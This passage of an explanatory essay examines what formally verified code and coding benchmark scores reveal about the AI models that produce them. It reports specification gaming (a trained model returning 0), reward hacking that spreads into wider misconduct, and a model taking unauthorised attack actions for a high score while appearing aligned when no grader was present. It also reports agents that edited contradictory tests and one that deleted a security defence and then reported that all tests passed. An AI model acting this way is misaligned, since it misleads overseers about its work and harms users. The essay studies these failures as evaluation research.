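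The equivalence proof rules out a specification looser than the code, but it doesn't detect errors that both share. If the program was meant to return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller, it would still pass with a specification that requires the smaller. The test also rejects some good specifications. Someone searching for 5 in the list [5, 5] may not care which position the program returns, but a specification that allows either position isn't equivalent to a program that always picks the first. The proofs were also too hard for 2025 models. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 75.81% of an older, simpler benchmark and none of the new one, even with four attempts per problem.

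Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replace the equivalence proof with tests. They run a program on some inputs, record the outputs, and alter them to make pairs that the program could never produce. The score is the share of these impossible pairs that the specification rejects. (They call this completeness, whereas Ye and colleagues call much the same property soundness and use "completeness" for its opposite.)

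Their example program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] the right answer is 5, and the altered answers are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list the altered answer is 99. Suppose the specification covers only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every entry. It then rejects only the 3 and scores 1/4. Requiring the result to be in the list as well rejects 14 and 100, which raises the score to 3/4. Adding a clause that requires −1 for the empty list raises it to 4/4.

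Huang and colleagues used this score as a reward in training, and gave no reward for vacuous specifications, which training might otherwise have favoured over serious attempts that failed to verify. On a test set of harder programs, their small model's specifications rejected 24.3% of the impossible pairs at the first attempt and GPT-5.1's rejected 19.6%, though GPT-5.1 passed verification slightly more often. Both figures are low. They also acknowledge that the tests measure how closely a specification fits the program, not the intent. If the program had a bug and returned the last number in the list, the tests would reward a specification that required the last number.

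Astrogator is a research system that checks model-written code in Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers. It first expresses the user's request in a formal query language that resembles English, so that the user can confirm that the query matches what they want. It then checks the code against the query. A knowledge base supplies facts about particular systems, which keeps the queries short. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

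A readable query makes a wrong requirement easier to spot, but a user can still overlook a missing one. People also have to trust the knowledge base. The approach probably succeeds largely because its subject is narrow and administrators make many similar requests. Designing a readable formal language for everything people might ask a program to do would be much harder.

### Why no proof can finish the job

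Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Barry Boehm described verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the need that led someone to ask for the system.

Proof cannot replace validation, because a proof can only relate formal statements. To prove that a specification S matches the user's intent, someone would first have to write the intent down formally, as T, and then prove that S and T are equivalent. They would still need to know whether T matches the intent, and proving that would take another formal statement. However many proofs they add, they still have to compare the last formal statement with the user's intent, which isn't formal.

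The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a broader version of this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He began with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning radar station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a large Soviet missile attack. A proof that the system met its specification wouldn't have helped if the specification didn't mention the moon. Smith argued that a proof of correctness establishes only that two formal objects, a program and a specification, are consistent with each other. He thought computer scientists should stop calling this "correctness".

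The argument seems right, but it only rules out proving that a specification matches the intent, and other evidence can still make a match likely. Two people who write specifications separately are unlikely to misplace the same bracket, so a proof that their versions agree is a reason to trust both. If the versions disagree, at least one needs rechecking. In the CLEVER audit, comparing specifications exposed most of the faulty reference specifications, while trying to prove programs correct against them exposed only about half.

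An agent's specification can also match the reference when both are wrong. Sosso and colleagues found three cases in which the agent's specification repeated the reference's error. In two others, the equivalence proof succeeded only because no program could meet either specification. CLEVER's equivalence theorem states that any program meeting one specification also meets the other, which is trivially true when no program meets either.

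Users often haven't decided exactly what they want, but the regress argument assumes they have. One CLEVER problem is to write a program that recognises dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy, without specifying whether a single-digit month is acceptable. Another is to find a root of a polynomial. The agents took this to mean an exact root, but the program had to return a fraction, and the only real root of x³ + 2 is irrational. The reference specification requires an approximate root, which the English description doesn't mention. Trying to formalise the request exposed the conflict, but only a person could decide how accurate the answer needed to be. Exposing undecided questions like this seems to be a benefit of writing specifications, even if nobody proves anything.

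### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Defenders of verification reply to the regress argument that, although people still have to judge the specification, reviewing a few lines is much easier than reviewing a whole program. They are clearly right about sorting. The same two conditions apply to a ten-line program and to one tuned for years, and a reviewer who understands them can check the output without reading the code. lean-zip, with its one-line round-trip theorem, is similar. In both cases, describing the result is much easier than explaining how to get it.

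Many programs consist largely of rules, such as a payroll program's rules about who gets paid what, and a full specification has to repeat them all. *The Specification Spectrum* claims that for messy real applications a formal specification is often much harder and longer to write than the program. It offers no measurements, but VERINA's small tasks give some idea of how much the lengths vary. The median specification there is 4 lines long and the median program 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program 38.

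Short specifications also need more careful review than their length suggests. The triangle formula fits on one line, yet the people who built the benchmark missed its error. A short specification may depend on definitions stored elsewhere. For example, "ys is a rearrangement of xs" is correct only if count is defined correctly. Reviewers should test a specification as well as read it, using right answers, wrong answers and inputs that the program has to handle. These tests can't establish that the specification is right, but trying a base of 2, a height of 3 and an area of 999 would have exposed the triangle error.

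Reviewers can also save effort by checking one short specification that applies to many programs. With Necula's safety policy, for example, experts can check a rule about memory access once and reuse it for every program that arrives with a proof. This guarantees less than a full specification would, since a sorting program can follow every memory rule and still return an empty list.

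## What proved programs show about the model that wrote them

Step 4 is the inference from "this model's proved programs are right" to "this model acts as intended elsewhere". The earlier steps concerned programs, which anyone can inspect, run and check again. This one concerns what a trained network will do on work that no checker has seen. The full argument has five premises:

1. A sound checker has accepted a proof of each program, and the programs run as the theorems describe.
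2. The specifications match what people wanted.
3. The tasks are representative of the work people will later give the model.
4. Nobody picked out the successes and threw away the failures.
5. Whatever leads the model to succeed on these tasks will also lead it to act as intended elsewhere.

The premise that proof checking is sound is well supported, apart from the occasional kernel bug. The premise about specifications is weaker, since many of the accepted proofs in the CLEVER audit relied on flawed problem definitions. But even if both premises hold for every program, the argument can fail, because it draws a conclusion about the model from proofs about the programs it wrote.

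### One request, infinitely many inputs

A proof that a program π returns the largest number in a list covers infinitely many lists, but the model M wrote π in response to a single prompt.

- What the proof establishes: for every input x that satisfies P, the output π(x) satisfies Q, where π is one reply of M to one prompt.
- What desirability requires: for every situation s in which people will use M, the reply M(s) is safe and does the job.

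The proof covers every input to π, but desirability concerns every input to M, so the proof is only one sample of M's behavior. M may still write a wrong program the next time it gets the same prompt, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The proofs that Serbanuta and colleagues collected cover an enormous number of program inputs, but only 1,325 requests to Claude, all of them for a Lean proof.

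The certainty of a theorem about a program doesn't extend to the model that wrote the program. A record of proved programs is inductive evidence about the model, as a record of good exam answers is about a student. It supports conclusions about the model's other behavior only if the sample is representative, all failures are counted, and there is reason to expect that whatever led the model to write correct programs also operates elsewhere.

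### Keeping the attempts that pass

People who use models to write proofs usually let them try many times and keep an attempt that passes. Suppose a generator writes a correct program and proof 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 60 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so

P(at least one success in 60 attempts) = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Someone who sees only the accepted program can't tell a generator that is right once in 20 attempts from one that is right every time, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how many drafts came before it. But the two generators would perform very differently on a job without a checker, such as writing a program from a vague request, where nothing automatically discards the bad attempts.

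Sixty attempts is few compared with the 25,600 candidates that the theorem-proving model Goedel-Prover tried for some of its hardest problems, a maximum Tan (2026) notes in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. With 25,600 independent attempts, a generator that succeeds once in 37,000 tries has an even chance of solving a problem.

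The assumption of independence matters because a generator could also average 5% by always solving one task in twenty and never solving the others, in which case extra attempts would gain nothing. Real models fall in between. To learn about the generator, people need to know how many attempts it made on each task and which tasks it never solved. They also need to know whether the developer trained several versions and released the one with the best record, since that is also selection.

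### How far one proof should move the odds

Necula's proof-carrying code works no matter who the producer is, so a successful check reveals little about the producer. By contrast, if a compression library with no proof has never lost a file in ten years of heavy use, that is some evidence that its author was careful, because a careless author's library would probably have lost one by now. With a proof checker, a careless author can keep trying until the checker accepts, and the result is as reliable as the careful author's.

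The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Suppose someone is already 90% confident that a model is desirable. Suppose also that a desirable model would produce an accepted proof for a given task with probability 0.80 and an undesirable one with probability 0.78. These figures are invented, but they are close together for a reason: writing proofs is a skill that capable models tend to share, whatever else is true of them. After one accepted proof, the probability that the model is desirable is

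(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.78) = 0.720 / 0.798 ≈ 0.902.

The proof raised confidence by about 0.2 percentage points. A failure would have been equally uninformative, lowering confidence to about 89.1%.

A hundred proofs are weaker evidence than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest, because the same skill lies behind all of them. Each proof has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.78, or about 1.026. Multiplying a hundred of these gives about 12.6, enough to raise the probability that the model is desirable from 0.90 to 0.991. But the multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether the model is desirable, success on one task tells us nothing about success on the next. Take the extreme case in which 80% of desirable models and 78% of undesirable ones can complete every proof, and the rest can complete none. The first proof shows that the model has the skill and raises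 the probability to 0.902, and the other 99 add nothing.

### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a kind of model whose answers can be checked without trusting the model itself. The paper starts with a student called Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that doesn't tell him whether 42 is right. The paper proposes training "self-proving" models, which back up each answer in an interactive proof. In such a proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, which may ask questions before it accepts or rejects.

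A verifier can be much weaker than the prover and still be hard to fool. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions one example, Freivalds' check of a matrix product. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two large square matrices A and B. The user fills a column r with random 0s and 1s, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they are equal. If C is correct, they always are. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry, which is multiplied by one of the entries of r when computing (AB − C)r. At most one of the two possible values of that entry of r can make the row's total zero, whatever the rest of r contains. Each check therefore catches the error with probability at least 1/2, and ten checks with fresh random columns miss it with probability at most 1/1,024. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, each check takes about three million multiplications,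 compared with a billion to compute the product in the ordinary way.

The calculation never mentions where C came from. Amit and colleagues make this a requirement, called soundness. If F(x) is the correct answer to input x and s is a small permitted error, then

for every prover, every x and every y ≠ F(x), the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

A model's success rate is measured over a distribution of inputs, μ. A model is β-self-proving if, for an input drawn at random from μ, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct with probability at least β. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. With β = 0.9 and ten rounds of Freivalds' check, that probability is at least 89.9%.

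Soundness is a property of the verifier and holds for each answer. When the verifier accepts 42, Bob can rely on that answer because no model could easily have got a wrong one past the check. Since that is true of any model, he has learned little about this one. To describe the model he needs β, which is only an average and depends on the inputs.

People may later ask different questions from those in μ. Suppose no input is more than K times as common in use as in μ. Each input on which the model fails then counts for at most K times as much, so

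failure rate in use ≤ K × (1 − β).

A model that fails on 1% of test inputs could therefore fail on up to 30% in use if K is 30. If people ask questions that μ never includes, the test result gives no bound. A verifier rejects most of these failures, which would otherwise look to Bob like any other reply, so he can look for the answer elsewhere.

Most tasks people give a model have no verifier as good as Freivalds' check, so some researchers try to train one. In a prover-verifier game, one network learns to convince another, which learns to judge correctly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies such games for tasks like checking code against an English description that nobody can practically turn into a formal specification. Ideally, the verifier would be hard for any prover to fool once the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither network can improve its strategy.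 Hammond and Adam-Day show that this can fail in the simplest version of the game, where the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. In that version, a pair of strategies can be an equilibrium without giving a valid proof system, and the reverse can also happen.

Zhang and colleagues consider a person as the verifier. They aim for "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the user can accept or reject a claim from checks alone, without seeing the model's internals. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the model replies, provided that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim and the person's error rate has a known bound. When they replaced the person with a second language model, which carries no such guarantee, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some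 pairs of models but not for others. Even where the guarantee holds, accepting a claim doesn't give the user a view of the model's internals.

### How well models do, and on what

The measured success rates are relevant to whether the tasks represent later use. In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues reported that off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on one especially hard set, and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. If five attempts were independent, a 29% success rate per attempt would produce an 82% success rate overall. Most of the tasks asked for a single function.

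Those rates are now mainly of historical interest, and newer benchmarks use larger tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds parts of 43 real software repositories in Lean. Thirty are Python projects, and the rest come from formal verification languages. The benchmark has 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because an unproved one could hide a bug. In August 2026 the best of four model configurations solved 27 of the 43 when it had to write both the code and the proofs. All four configurations failed on the same ten repositories, even when given working code.

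Single-function tasks can't reveal these failures. Agents tended to work on each specification separately, although the hard repositories needed a shared library of intermediate results. They also rewrote functions in ways that broke proofs in other files. In easier cases, being free to choose the code helped them, because they could replace a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is legitimate, but if no specification limits the running time, an algorithm chosen because it is easy to verify may be noticeably slower for the user.

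Even within verified programming, success on small tasks is a poor guide to success on large ones. Giving legal advice or talking with a distressed user differs from verified programming much more than large programming tasks differ from small ones. A specification defines exactly what counts as success, and most of the model's later uses don't come with one.

### Training on the checker's verdict

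The remaining premise is about why a model succeeds. Training might have made it good at working out what people want and doing it, or good at getting the checker to accept its proofs. On tasks with perfect specifications, both kinds of model produce the same record.

Developers increasingly use checkers in training as well as in testing, through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Amit and colleagues show exactly what this does when the reward is a verifier's acceptance. Write t for a complete exchange between model and verifier, p(t) for the probability of that exchange given the model's weights, and Acc(t) for 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it doesn't. The model's acceptance rate is the sum of Acc(t) p(t) over all exchanges. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so as to raise the rate fastest,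 is

∇ Σ Acc(t) p(t) = Σ Acc(t) p(t) ∇log p(t).

The trainer samples an exchange and, if the verifier accepted the program, adjusts the weights to make that exchange more likely. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. The update doesn't depend on why the verifier accepted, so a program that returns a constant and happens to meet a weak specification gets as much credit as a proper algorithm.

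Tan trained a small open model with seven billion weights on 618 Dafny tasks, each with an English description, a formal specification and an empty function to fill in. The reward was 1 if the program compiled and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if the model had altered the specification or made Dafny skip the proof. On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't quite the share of tasks solved.

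Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks. One of them, called Cowbell Packing, came with a specification that required only that the result not be negative. The model's entire program was

```
result := 0;
```

The program is an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a specification while missing its intent. Dafny correctly accepted the program because it met the formal specification, but the prompt also described the intended task in English.

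Another task asked for the area of a farm that remains after some land is taken up. The specification included a helper function with the formula a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal it, so the model called the helper. Tan counts this as gaming too, since the model didn't work anything out. The farm program is poor evidence of skill, but it isn't a poor program like the cowbell one, because it gives the user the right area.

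Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from shortcuts. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate whether the specifications in the wider collection were faithful, non-trivial and didn't give away the answer. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source passed. A new run on filtered tasks from several sources peaked at an average reward of 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the loss of shortcuts can't explain the whole difference between the runs. When Tan let a model repair its work using Dafny's error messages, the share of filtered tasks it solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, so a model can also learn real skill from verifier reward.

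Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, guard against cheating more carefully. Their training gives partial credit for each part of the proof that passes verification, and an audit can override the verifier's result. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one between 2 and 3. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores below 0, and one that assumes what it should have proved scores −2 or less, which is lower than the score for submitting nothing.

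This removes the incentive for the obvious forms of cheating. It wouldn't catch the cowbell program, which changes no specification, assumes nothing, and would get the bonus for a complete proof. Auditing the model's answer can't fix a weak specification that came with the task.

Gaming also affects the odds. Suppose desirable models attempt the intended task and get an accepted proof with probability 0.80, while undesirable ones take any route the checker allows and get one with probability 0.90. An accepted proof then lowers the probability that the model is desirable from 0.90 to about 0.889. On tasks with weak specifications, a very high success rate could be a slightly bad sign.

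### Whether learned cheating spreads

Returning 0 for a cowbell problem is harmless in itself, but it would matter much more if a model that learns to seek acceptance in training then behaves badly in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's real training environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the work.

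Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the result with four open models and a programming environment in which they left three ways to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings, but the wider misconduct was less consistent. In the worst runs of that version, the overall rate of misaligned responses was between 4.0% and 6.4%, and the largest model barely changed. A model that learned about the cheats from synthetic documents reached 12.8%, mostly because of one test on which it misbehaved 65% of the time. Its control run, with the cheats disabled, also drifted towards misconduct. Learning to cheat in training therefore seems able to lead to wider misconduct, but it doesn't do so reliably, and these experiments don't establish what determines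 whether it does.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment with a much larger model and 80 real training environments that the company knew were open to cheating. Hubinger, whose standard of desirability this discussion uses, was one of the researchers. In simulations, the trained model took severe unauthorised actions to get a high score, including attacks on other computer systems. The model never made such attacks before this training. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy.

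This is strong evidence against assuming that whatever makes a model succeed in training also makes it behave well elsewhere. The model succeeded largely by pursuing the grader's approval, so it behaved very differently depending on whether there was a grader and what the grader rewarded. Someone who watched the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

The evidence applies less directly to proof checkers. The cheating in these experiments exploited flawed tests and graders. A sound checker with good specifications gives a model far fewer chances to cheat during training, and so less opportunity to learn the habit, which is a good argument for verifier reward over test-based reward. Exploiting a weak specification is also milder than tampering with a test, because the model stays within the rules it was given. It may have a weaker effect on the model's conduct on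 other tasks, or none, but Tan's experiments don't show which because they cover only program verification.

### What consistent success does show

A fair objection to the calculation with 0.80 and 0.78 is that it treats safety and competence at the task as one thing, when they are separate parts of desirability. The same observation is strong evidence about competence alone. If a model solves either 95% or 5% of tasks of a certain kind at the first attempt, a single first-attempt success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, which turns even odds into 95% confidence in the higher rate. Three such successes on independently chosen tasks give a ratio of 6,859. A few successes therefore make luck an implausible explanation, as long as someone also counts the failures and the specifications are sound.

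Some of this competence carries over to work outside the training set. After Ma and colleagues' training, the success rate at writing code with proofs rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof, which is based on real bug reports from Python projects. The models also improved on three problem sets excluded from training, including one in Verus, a verifier that the training did not use. Training with a simple pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0% on the Dafny programs, so the training method matters as well as having a checker.

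A SWE-Proof program is a verified model of the behaviour that a bug fix requires, written separately from the project's own code. The most relevant result is for the agent's fixes to the project itself, which the proof doesn't cover. The share of these fixes that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, which is evidence that learning to write proofs can go along with better unproved code. More than a quarter of the fixes still failed, so a lot can still go wrong between a proved model and a working fix. But fixing the project is harder than proving the model of it, so this failure rate doesn't mean that a quarter of the proved programs were wrong.

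A company hardly needs step 4 if it uses a model only to write programs against specifications that its engineers have reviewed, and checks every proof before running anything. It doesn't have to infer how the model behaves elsewhere, because it never uses the model elsewhere. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time is slow and expensive, but its accepted programs are as trustworthy as anyone's. This is probably the best argument for verified code generation, and it works because the company doesn't need to trust the model.

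An accepted proof covers only the finished program. Ma and colleagues' agent works for up to twenty turns, running code and calling tools, and the proof does not show what it did in those turns. A company that gives such an agent network access or passwords has to control its behavior in some other way, such as by running it in a sealed environment.

In proof tasks, the choices that the checker leaves open can be better evidence of a model's conduct than the accepted proof. On Cowbell Packing, Dafny would accept a program that returns 0, and it would also accept one that does what the English description asks, provided the result is never negative. If desirable models write the intended program 95% of the time and undesirable ones 50% of the time, seeing that program raises the probability of desirability from 0.90 to about 0.945. This rise is about twenty times as large as the one from the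 accepted proof in the earlier calculation. These figures are also invented, and a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual.

A model can also report that a specification is wrong instead of exploiting it. Vero accepts formal proofs that a specification is impossible to meet or that the reference code is incorrect, and such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The agents in the CLEVER audit often reported faults too, but they also proved programs correct against flawed problem definitions, and an accepted proof alone doesn't show whether the agent had noticed the flaw.

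## What benchmark scores show about a model

Developers usually report benchmark scores, such as 80.9%, as evidence about a model, rather than a single accepted proof. A score is better evidence for step 4 than a hand-picked proof because it counts failures as well as successes. But it still describes only the model's performance on the chosen tasks, under the marking rule that someone wrote for them.

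### What a score estimates

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, describe evaluation with a few simple ingredients. A distribution D covers the inputs people care about and how often each comes up. The model M gives an answer M(x) to each input x. A scoring rule then assigns a number f(x), which is 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The model's success rate is the average of f over the whole of D:

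p = E[f(x)], for x drawn at random from D.

Nobody can run every task in D, so a benchmark uses a sample x₁, …, xₙ, and its users report

score = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n.

If a benchmark's tasks are drawn independently at random from a larger distribution of tasks, a model's score is probably close to its success rate on that distribution. For example, a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

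That may be precise enough for choosing a coding assistant, but safety often depends on rare failures. Suppose a model gets through 300 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is ε, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. For ε = 0.01,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so a model that fails once in a hundred uses would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing every trial. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, or up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The real number may be zero, but the trials can't rule out thousands. For n clean trials the limit is roughly 3/n, so it would take about three million of them to support a limit of one failure in a million.

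In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a bug affecting one input in 10,000 has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 random tests. A proof removes this sampling error for the program because it covers every input. The model's failure rate must still be estimated from a sample of the programs it writes. If all 300 programs in a sample are proved correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is still about 1%.

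The trials also have to be independent. If someone runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the model always does the same thing on the same task, the 300 results count as only 30 trials and the limit rises to about 9.5%. Real benchmarks fall between this case and full independence, since their tasks often come from a few sources and resemble each other.

Like the success rate of a self-proving model, the limit applies only if real requests resemble those in the test. If 2% of real requests are of a kind the test never included, and the model fails on half of them, those requests alone produce 10,000 failures per million requests.

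### Four claims a score might support

Even a perfectly measured success rate can mislead people about what a model can do. People use the same score to support different claims, so they have to judge its construct validity separately for each one.

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, concerns a fault in the web framework Django that let usernames end with a line break. The fix changes a couple of characters in a search pattern. If a model passes this task and many like it, someone might conclude that

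- the model's answers to these items are correct;
- the model is competent at the skill, so it could fix similar faults in unfamiliar code;
- the model works by the intended method, which is to read the code and find the fault;
- the model has the intended aims, so it tries to do what the user wants even where no test will check.

A model can get a benchmark item right by answering from memory, which is weak evidence that it could repair code it has never seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of a Django task, could recite details of the task and its fix, including the exact pattern. Even a model that can repair unfamiliar code may still cut corners when it expects nobody to look.

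A higher score on the same benchmark mostly strengthens the claim about the benchmark's items. Other claims about the model need different evidence, such as its performance on new tasks or its behavior in situations where a model with the wrong aims would act differently.

### When the scoring is wrong

The claim about the items can also be false if the scoring rule is faulty. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change. The model is not shown the tests, which check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

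In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks the tests required specific implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

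One task is to add variable types to the diagrams that a tool draws of programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution fails if the programmer chose another. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for all three that the original fix corrected.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. If nobody could pass them without luck or inside knowledge, the highest score possible without either would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

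OpenAI searched more widely for memorised tasks by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how much of their scores came from memory.

The audit was also better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lax, because it sampled tasks that o3 often failed. Lax tests let bad fixes pass, so most tasks with that fault would have fallen outside the sample. Amrollahi and colleagues cite UTBoost, a 2025 project that generated extra tests for SWE-bench and found 92 wrong fixes that had passed the original tests. When another group expanded the tests of HumanEval, an older benchmark, about a third of the solutions that had previously passed failed the expanded set.

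OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro later in 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The usual faults were tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out something the tests required, tests that missed incomplete fixes, and descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers didn't review the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

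The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes must have come from broken ones. A pass on a broken task may mean only that the tests were lax or that the model guessed an unstated requirement. Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, however. Even if the best model passed all 249 of them, it also passed at least 338 sound tasks, about twice as many as the earlier model passed in total. Models therefore improved a lot, but what they improved at is less certain than the scores suggest.

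### Tests that contradict the task

A deliberately faulty test can also be useful. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, alters the tests in coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. No program can then both follow the description and pass the tests. An agent that detects the conflict can report it. Passing requires departing from the description, so a high score is a bad sign.

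According to the summary in *SPECGUARD* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), agents rarely reported the conflict and commonly edited the tests or wrote the expected answers directly into the program. The paper's own headline result is that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of such tasks drawn from SWE-bench.

They also give an example of the harm this can do. In a session-fixation attack, someone plants a session identifier in a victim's browser, waits for the victim to log in, and then uses it to get into the account. The usual defence is to issue a new identifier at certain moments. One task explicitly asked the agent to keep this defence, but an altered test could pass only if it was removed. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed. A benchmark that counts passing tests would have given it a perfect score.

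Tasks like these give evidence about the model's aims, because they separate pleasing the grader from doing what the user asked. They are an imperfect measure, since an agent might reasonably suppose, as human programmers sometimes do, that the tests are right and the description is out of date. That would excuse following the tests, but not editing them or reporting success without mentioning the conflict.

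### Proving the conflict before the agent starts

SpecGuard, the system that Biyani and Dvijotham built, tries to catch contradictory tasks before any agent works on them. It uses a language model in three roles. The first reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right. The last writes a connector, which feeds each tested case into the specification and compares the results. Lean then checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both sides:

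¬∃ f such that Spec(f) and Test(f).

One task concerns a Django function that must print years with four digits. The generated specification converts the year to text and pads it with zeros on the left to four characters. For the year 1 it gives 0001, while the altered test requires 001. Lean computes the first value and confirms that it differs from the second. The proof is simple because the specification is itself a program that Lean can run, so the difficult work is in the translations.

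Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated the system on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests, and on the original versions to measure false alarms.

| Model | Conflicts detected | Of all conflicts, certified by a Lean proof | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
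| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |

A simpler alternative to SpecGuard has GPT-5.6 Sol read the task and give its opinion five times, then takes a majority vote. The vote wrongly cleared 39.8% of the conflicted tasks, nearly five times SpecGuard's rate with the same model. But it also detected slightly more conflicts, 60.2% against 57.0%, and raised false alarms on only 2.3% of the original tasks. SpecGuard's advantage comes from answering "inconclusive" where the vote gives a confident wrong answer. Letting inconclusive tasks through would miss 43% of conflicts, slightly more than the vote misses. Holding them back would catch about 92% of conflicts, but would also hold back about 24% of the original tasks.

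False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. If 100 of 1,000 tasks contain conflicts, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates imply 57 correct alarms and 54 false ones. The false-alarm rate may be somewhat overstated, though, because OpenAI's audits suggest that some original SWE-bench tasks contain real conflicts.

A Lean proof makes a verdict easier to check, but it covers only the translations. It doesn't show that the specification matches the description, that the translated tests match the real ones, or that the connector compares the right things. To see how often these assumptions hold, an expert examined 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and classed 52 as faithful, 2 as weak and 6 as spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, while 4 of Kimi's 15 and 2 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15 were spurious.

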